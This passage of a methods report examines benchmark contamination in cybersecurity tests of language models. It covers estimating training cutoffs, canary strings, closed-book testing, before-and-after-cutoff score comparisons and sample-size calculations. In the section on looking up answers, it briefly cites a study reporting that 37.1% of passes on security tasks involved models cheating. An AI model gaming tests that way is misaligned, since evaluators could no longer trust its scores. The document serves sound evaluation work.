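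For a model with no published training cutoff, it is safer to use the release date or the day the developer first uploaded the weights.

### Estimating a cutoff from a model's behaviour

Researchers can also estimate a cutoff without asking the developer or the model. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) did this in *Dated Data*, using the fact that Wikipedia keeps old versions of its articles. They took the same articles as they stood at different times and measured how well a model predicted each version. Their measure was perplexity, which is lower when the text surprises the model less. For a text of n tokens,

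perplexity = exp(−(1 ÷ n) × Σ log P(token t | all tokens before t))

If a model assigns the highest probability to the early 2020 versions of Wikipedia articles, it was probably trained mostly on a copy of Wikipedia made around then. Cheng and colleagues call this date the effective cutoff. It can differ between sources, and might be older for Wikipedia than for news.

The effective cutoffs often differed from the stated ones. Cheng and colleagues examined open training datasets and found two reasons. New releases of Common Crawl contain many old pages, and the programs that remove duplicates often miss versions of a page that differ only slightly. Both tend to leave a model with more old text than its stated cutoff suggests.

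A tester could try the same method with MITRE ATT&CK, whose past editions are public. If a model predicts the "Defense Evasion" text better than the "Stealth" text that replaced some of it in April 2026, it has probably learned mainly from older editions. The method needs token probabilities, which closed models usually don't provide.

The effective cutoff is also the wrong date for a contamination check, because it reflects when most of the training text dates from, while contamination depends on the newest document. A model could have learned ATT&CK almost entirely from 2024 editions and still have been trained on a benchmark published in 2026.

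A more useful test is to ask about facts from after the stated cutoff. The tester could take 50 CVE numbers first published after that date and ask the model, without tools, which product each one affects. Suppose guessing succeeds 5% of the time, because some products have so many vulnerabilities. A model that is only guessing would then get two or three right on average. It would have about a 3 in 1,000 chance of getting eight or more right, so a score that high would be strong evidence that the stated date is too early. The tester could measure the real guessing rate by giving the same questions to an older model, released before any of the 50 CVEs were public.

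This test can show that a published cutoff date is wrong, but it can't confirm that the date is right. Models forget most of what appears only once in their training data, so a model that gets none of the 50 right may still have been trained on some of the records.

Arjmandi prepared a related check by hiding unique strings, called canaries, in the study's private tasks. If a model can reproduce a canary, the task has leaked, even if the model's published cutoff is earlier than the task. The study never ran this check on its models, so it relies on the published cutoffs and the privacy of the tasks to guard against contamination.

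### Which errors do harm

If a model's effective cutoff is earlier than the stated one, relying on the stated date makes the test smaller than it could be but does not contaminate it. For example, if the developer states June 2026 but the model learned nothing from after March, a tester who relies on the June date will leave out three months of usable questions.

If the model's data really ran to August, the tester would count questions from July and August as post-cutoff even though the model might have trained on them. The scores could then be too high with no visible sign of a problem. So it makes sense to use the latest date in any official document, even when that date is probably later than the real cutoff.

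### Looking up answers during a test

Even an accurate training cutoff doesn't prevent a model from looking up answers during the test. New questions based on CVE records are especially at risk because the records are already online.

This is a serious problem for practical security tests, which models need tools to complete. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports that 37.1% of passes on a set of security tasks involved cheating.

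A closed-book knowledge test avoids the problem because the model has no browser, files or network access. The tester still has to make sure the test is closed-book. GPT-6 Astra, for example, supports web search, and a chat app may search without being asked. It is safer to send the questions through the developer's API with every tool switched off, and to keep the full responses as evidence that the model made no searches.

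The prompt also needs checking, because a model tested through an app may know recent facts that it didn't learn in training. For example, the prompt in Anthropic's apps included information about events after Opus 5's stated cutoff.

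## How much does exposure change cybersecurity scores?

Chai and colleagues raised MMLU scores by more than 20 points by deliberately including the questions in training data. In earlier experiments summarised in *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, the benefit grew with model size and the number of copies in the training data.

The security studies below compare a model's scores on questions it may have seen and questions it is less likely to have seen, rather than planting questions in this way. None shows a large effect of exposure. But the two groups of questions usually differ in other ways, and most of the studies are too small to detect a five-point difference.

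### MMLU compared with Cisco exams

Keppler, Kunz and colleagues, much the same team that later built CyberCertBench, tested models from mid-2024 in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Cybersecurity Knowledge with Cisco Certificates*. They used the 100 questions of MMLU Computer Security and 100 from each of two Cisco exams, the entry-level CCNA and the more advanced CCNP. They ran every test five times with the answer options in a different order. They reasoned that a model that had memorised MMLU should do noticeably worse on the Cisco exams, because MMLU is all over the internet and the Cisco questions are less widespread.

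Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 scored about as well on the Cisco exams as on MMLU. Mistral Large 2, Qwen 2 and especially Phi-3 scored clearly lower on the Cisco exams than on MMLU. Keppler and colleagues suggest that these three models may have overfitted to MMLU, or even trained on its test questions, though they say they don't want to accuse any company. They also note that Llama 3's makers say they had a separate team collect the training data and gave it an incentive to avoid benchmarks.

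The Cisco questions may simply be harder. If they halved every model's odds of answering correctly, a model that scores 90% on MMLU would score about 82% on them (its odds would fall from 9:1 to 4.5:1), and a model that scores 75% would score 60% (from 3:1 to 1.5:1). The weaker model would lose 15 points and the stronger one 8, even if neither had seen any of the questions. Contamination could produce a similar pattern. If both models had memorised the MMLU answers equally well, the weaker one would have gained more, because it would otherwise have got more of them wrong. The size of the drop therefore doesn't show which explanation is right.

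Other details support difficulty as the explanation. Some Cisco questions have several correct options, while MMLU questions have one, and one of the Phi-3 models often failed to follow the instruction to "choose two". Another Phi-3 model gained more than 10 points on the CCNA exam when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, so some of its low score came from the prompt. Phi-3 may well have been trained on MMLU, but this comparison is weak evidence for it.

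The Cisco questions aren't a reliable baseline either, because the team scraped them from a public exam-preparation site. A model could score similarly on both tests because it learned the subject or because both sets of questions were in its training data.

### Cryptography questions with and without published solutions

*AICrypto* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) looks for contamination in a cryptography benchmark with 135 multiple-choice questions and 150 hacking challenges. The multiple-choice questions come from university exams and public practice sites. Experts rewrote all of them, changing the numbers in calculations and shuffling the answer options.

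To check the result, the team searched the web for each question, took the first ten results and measured what fraction of the question's five-word sequences appeared in the closest match. The median overlap was 0.0. Only 12 questions had an overlap above 0.3, and 4 of those were above 0.5.

This is good evidence that the rewritten text is not online, but it doesn't show that the models had never seen the original questions. In Chai and colleagues' experiment, rewording removed little of the benefit of a leak. Scores on questions with high and low overlap were also not compared, though the comparison would have shown little because the best model got 132 of the 135 questions right.

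The hacking challenges allow a more direct comparison because the organisers had published official solutions to 85 of them and not to the other 65. In each challenge, the model gets a flawed encryption program and has to recover a secret text. All 17 models did worse on the 85 challenges with published solutions, though they should have done better on these if they were recalling solutions. The table gives five examples.

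| Model | Solved, official solution online (of 85) | Solved, no official solution online (of 65) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.1% | 67.7% |
| o3-high | 47.1% | 63.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.5% | 36.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20.0% | 29.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10.6% | 13.8% |

(The published table gives 10.59% for DeepSeek-V3 in both columns, but 9 of 65 is 13.8%.)

Wang and colleagues conclude that contamination has not meaningfully inflated the results. But a published solution can't make a challenge harder, so the 85 challenges with published solutions must have been harder to begin with. Gemini scored 21 points lower on them than on the other 65, and the difference in difficulty would have hidden a five-point gain from recall. The agreement between 17 models is weaker evidence than it seems, because they all attempted the same challenges. Players may also have posted their own solutions to some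 of the 65.

SRE-Bench's comparison of public and private compressors has the same weakness, since the programs differ in difficulty as well as in exposure.

### Scores before and after the training cutoff

Several teams have split a benchmark at each model's training cutoff. If exposure helps, scores should be higher on the older items.

*PentestEval* applies this split to nine models at five stages of breaking into a website. Each model searches for possible weaknesses, discards those that don't apply, decides which to attack first, writes the attack code and repairs code that fails. The table gives scores from 0 to 1, with the older vulnerabilities first in each cell. Attack code has separate scores for whether it runs and whether it achieves its purpose.

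| Model | Finding weaknesses | Filtering | Choosing the attack | Code runs | Code works | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.32 / 0.20 | 0.45 / 0.14 | 0.48 / 0.20 | 0.63 / 0.74 | 0.00 / 0.29 | 0.67 / 0.61 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 0.44 / 0.14 | 0.47 / 0.58 | 0.45 / 0.16 | 0.41 / 0.70 | 0.06 / 0.36 | 0.50 / 0.63 |
| GPT-4o | 0.51 / 0.21 | 0.57 / 0.51 | 0.42 / 0.47 | 0.65 / 0.73 | 0.06 / 0.55 | 0.58 / 0.58 |
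| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.12 / 0.00 | 0.42 / 0.66 | 0.54 / 0.35 | 0.67 / 0.57 | 0.00 / 0.43 | 0.69 / 0.90 |
| Qwen-Plus | 0.41 / 0.23 | 0.63 / 0.47 | 0.34 / 0.43 | 0.50 / 0.86 | 0.13 / 0.71 | 0.38 / 0.85 |
| Qwen-Max | 0.39 / 0.19 | 0.72 / 0.45 | 0.46 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.76 | 0.00 / 0.71 | 0.44 / 0.75 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.43 / 0.33 | 0.50 / 0.33 | 0.36 / 0.25 | 0.85 / 0.81 | 0.13 / 0.57 | 0.38 / 0.75 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.16 / 0.00 | 0.63 / 0.52 | 0.54 / 0.40 | 0.70 / 0.77 | 0.00 / 0.43 | 0.38 / 0.75 |
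| Claude 3.7 | 0.52 / 0.24 | 0.80 / 0.77 | 0.47 / 0.27 | 0.00 / 0.75 | 0.00 / 0.75 | 0.56 / 0.65 |
| Models better on older items | 9 of 9 | 7 of 9 | 7 of 9 | 2 of 9 | 0 of 9 | 1 of 9 |

Every model was better at finding older vulnerabilities, by 0.20 on average, but worse at writing working attacks on them, by 0.49 on average. The paper concludes that older vulnerabilities bring no consistent advantage, which is true of the table as a whole, but the gaps within each of these two columns all run in the same direction.

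Memory could explain the first result but not the second. A more likely cause of both is that the "newer" group also contains the 83 weaknesses that are undisclosed or have no CVE, such as weak passwords and wrong settings. These are hard to find by searching public databases, but some are probably easy to exploit once the tester points them out. An attack on a CVE can be much more intricate (one in the benchmark needs twelve parameters). The split therefore compares two types of weakness as much as two periods. The cutoffs are also uncertain for three of the nine models, Qwen-Plus, Qwen-Max and DeepSeek-V3, because they come from an unofficial website.

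*JavaVulBench* (Szolnoki and Antal, 2026) uses F1 to score how well models judge whether a piece of Java code is vulnerable. The test set for this comparison has 12,139 pieces of code, but Szolnoki and Antal ran the large models on a sample of 200 to save money.

| Model | Cutoff | Test set, before / after cutoff | F1, whole sample | F1, after cutoff only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Oct 2023 | 1,516 / 10,623 | 0.488 | 0.528 |
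| GPT-4.1 Mini | June 2024 | 3,880 / 8,259 | 0.296 | 0.323 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | July 2024 | 5,299 / 6,840 | 0.302 | 0.286 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Mar 2025 | 7,194 / 4,945 | 0.444 | 0.480 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | June 2024 | Not given | 0.152 | 0.213 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | Sept 2024 | Not given | 0.207 | 0.270 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | Sept 2024 | Not given | 0.138 | 0.186 |
| CodeLlama 13B | July 2023 | Not given | 0.331 | 0.331 |

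Six of the eight models scored higher on the newer code alone, one scored lower and one scored the same. Szolnoki and Antal write that their four strongest models all gained, which conflicts with the drop in DeepSeek-V3's score. They suspect that the older vulnerabilities are harder.

The comparison is crude because the whole sample includes the newer code, and the table has no separate score for the older code. If the sample has the same make-up as the whole dataset, only about 80 pieces of code date from after Claude's cutoff, and perhaps 14 of those are vulnerable, so one or two different answers could produce a gap of this size. F1 also tends to rise with the share of vulnerable code, which may differ between the periods.

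The team behind the same benchmark took a more controlled measurement using small models it trained itself. When the team split the code at random, related code from one project could end up in both the training and test sets. When it kept each project in only one set, UniXcoder's F1 fell from 0.446 to 0.298 and GraphCodeBERT's from 0.343 to 0.256. Some of that drop comes from losing the benefit of having seen similar code, and some from the ordinary difficulty of an unfamiliar project. The result suggests that fine-tuning on data resembling the test can inflate scores, but it doesn't measure how much a large model gains from seeing a few web pages.

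Two studies of practical tasks give enough detail to calculate a margin of error. In *CyberGym* (2025), models write an input that triggers a known flaw in open-source software. *Patch-to-PoC* (2026) tests one AI agent, in two configurations, on a similar task for the Linux kernel.

| Study and model | Success before cutoff | Success after cutoff | Gap in points, with 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
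| CyberGym, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.9% of 1,419 | 12.5% of 88 | −0.6 ± 7 |
| CyberGym, GPT-4.1 | 9.7% of 1,365 | 5.6% of 142 | +4.1 ± 4 |
| CyberGym, GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 7.7% of 1,394 | 8.0% of 113 | −0.2 ± 5 |
| CyberGym, o4-mini | 2.4% of 1,365 | 2.8% of 142 | −0.4 ± 3 |
| Patch-to-PoC, Medium | 48.3% of 58 | 45.2% of 42 | +3 ± 20 |
| Patch-to-PoC, XHigh | 58.6% of 58 | 52.4% of 42 | +6 ± 20 |

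None of these gaps is statistically significant by the studies' own tests, but this doesn't rule out an effect. GPT-4.1's success rate fell by two-fifths, and the data are consistent with anything from almost no difference to one of about eight percentage points. *Patch-to-PoC* goes too far in concluding that success is not sensitive to the cutoff, because a study of only 100 bugs could easily have missed a gap of 15 percentage points.

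These are all practical tasks. For knowledge questions, the best comparison is still the one in CTIBench, where four of five models did slightly worse on the CVEs they might have seen.

### Why newer questions may be easier or harder

A model's score can change with the date of the questions even when memorization isn't the cause. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, sorted benchmark questions by year and tested two GPT-5.6 models on each year. Both models did better on later years when the questions were about news articles, but worse on a task about scientific citations. The newest news articles are from 2020, years before these models finished training, so the training cutoff can't explain the rise in news scores.

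The team then ran 19 open models on 12 datasets, including one of 132,103 NVD records with CWE labels and one of 116,711 with severity ratings. Overall, the older a score was, the worse it predicted performance on later questions. In *LLMs for Software Vulnerability Prediction and Prioritization*, Ullah, Khan and colleagues (2026) reviewed 23 studies on assessing and ranking vulnerabilities and likewise found that reported accuracy isn't stable over time.

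Topics also shift over time. *Predicting CVSS and CWE from CVE Descriptions with Fine-Tuned Small Language Models* (2026) trains on CVEs from 2022 and 2023 and tests on CVEs from 2024. The training set has 464 weakness types, and the newer set has 512. The change is mostly among rare types, since the 100 most common types in training still cover 91.7% of the newer records. A score that weights every type equally would therefore be more sensitive to this change than plain accuracy.

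Labelling may be the biggest problem for the newest models. NIST began labelling only priority CVEs in April 2026, the month of GPT-6 Astra's documented cutoff. Any difference between that model's scores on older and newer NVD items could therefore reflect the change in labelling policy as well as exposure. Priority CVEs may have clearer descriptions, which would make the newer items easier and hide any benefit of exposure to the older ones.

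A tester can check for such differences before comparing scores. In *Patch-to-PoC*, race conditions, an especially hard type of bug, made up 24.1% of the older group and 23.8% of the newer one, so their share can't have caused the gap.

Another option is to compare only items of similar difficulty. *FIRE-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can rediscover published scientific findings, sorts 40 tasks into easy, medium and hard. With o4-mini, the agent scored 64.6 on older easy tasks and 42.1 on newer ones, but 12.2 on older hard tasks and 20.1 on newer ones. Scores were not consistently higher on older tasks, but splitting 40 tasks by both difficulty and age leaves very few in each of the six groups, and the margins of error are wide.

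### How many questions a comparison needs

For a model with accuracy p on two groups of n₁ and n₂ questions, the 95% margin on the difference is

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

With 100 questions in each group and accuracy near 80%, the 95% margin of error for the difference between the groups' scores is about 11 points. If a model scores 84% on the older questions and 76% on the newer ones, the 8-point gap could easily be chance. Running the same questions five times, as the Cisco study did, reduces noise from option order but doesn't replace a larger set of questions.

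Planning a study takes a stricter calculation, because the tester wants a good chance of detecting an effect that is really there. The usual target is 80%, which statisticians call 80% power. The number of questions needed in each group is then

n = 2 × p × (1 − p) × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ gap²

| Gap to detect, at 80% accuracy | Questions needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 20 points | About 60 |
| 10 points | About 250 |
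| 5 points | About 1,000 |
| 3 points | About 2,800 |
| 2 points | About 6,300 |

The gap in a real benchmark may well be near the bottom of this table. Suppose a fifth of the older questions leaked, and the model gets 95% of those right instead of 80%. Its score on the older group rises by 0.20 × 15 = 3 points. Detecting that rise takes about 2,800 questions in each group, so a benchmark of 100 questions could reveal only a very large leak.

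Adding old questions doesn't help much when new ones are scarce. With 100 new questions and an unlimited number of old ones, the margin of error on the gap is still about 8 points. With ten new questions, as in the fresh set that Hou and colleagues built, the true gap would have to be about 35 points to give an 80% chance of detecting it. Jang and colleagues had only three distinct post-cutoff CVEs and were right not to calculate a separate success rate for them.

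CTIBench comes closest to the required size, with 1,000 CVEs in each of its two sets. Mosievskiy's classifier scored 75.6% on the newer set, and he calculates a 95% interval of 72.8% to 78.2%. The margin of error on a difference between the two sets is therefore just under 4 points, so a five-point effect would probably have been visible if the sets had been equally difficult.

Large samples are feasible for CVE questions. *Predicting CVSS and CWE from CVE Descriptions with Fine-Tuned Small Language Models* counts 36,325 usable records with 2024 identifiers, or about 100 a day, far more than AthenaBench kept from 2025. At that rate, 1,000 new records would appear in ten days, though it will take longer now that NIST labels fewer of them. Experts would need 3,000 hours to write 1,000 questions by hand, at three hours each.

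### Using a second model to allow for difficulty

Adding questions reduces chance error but doesn't correct for differences in difficulty between old and new questions. Comparing the model with one that has an earlier cutoff can help. Suppose model A's training data ends in January and model B's in June. Questions from February to May are new to A, but B may have seen them. Questions from before January are exposed for both. If B's lead over A is larger on the February-to-May questions than on the older ones, exposure may be the reason, because both models answered the same questions in each period.

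The tester should compare odds rather than percentage points. In the Cisco example, harder questions alone widened the gap between the two models from 15 points to 22, but B's odds of answering correctly stayed at three times A's (9 ÷ 3 before and 4.5 ÷ 1.5 after). If B's odds are three times A's on the older questions and four times A's on those only B could have seen, greater difficulty is a less likely explanation. B may simply be better at the newer topics, which the tester can check with questions from after June that neither model has seen.
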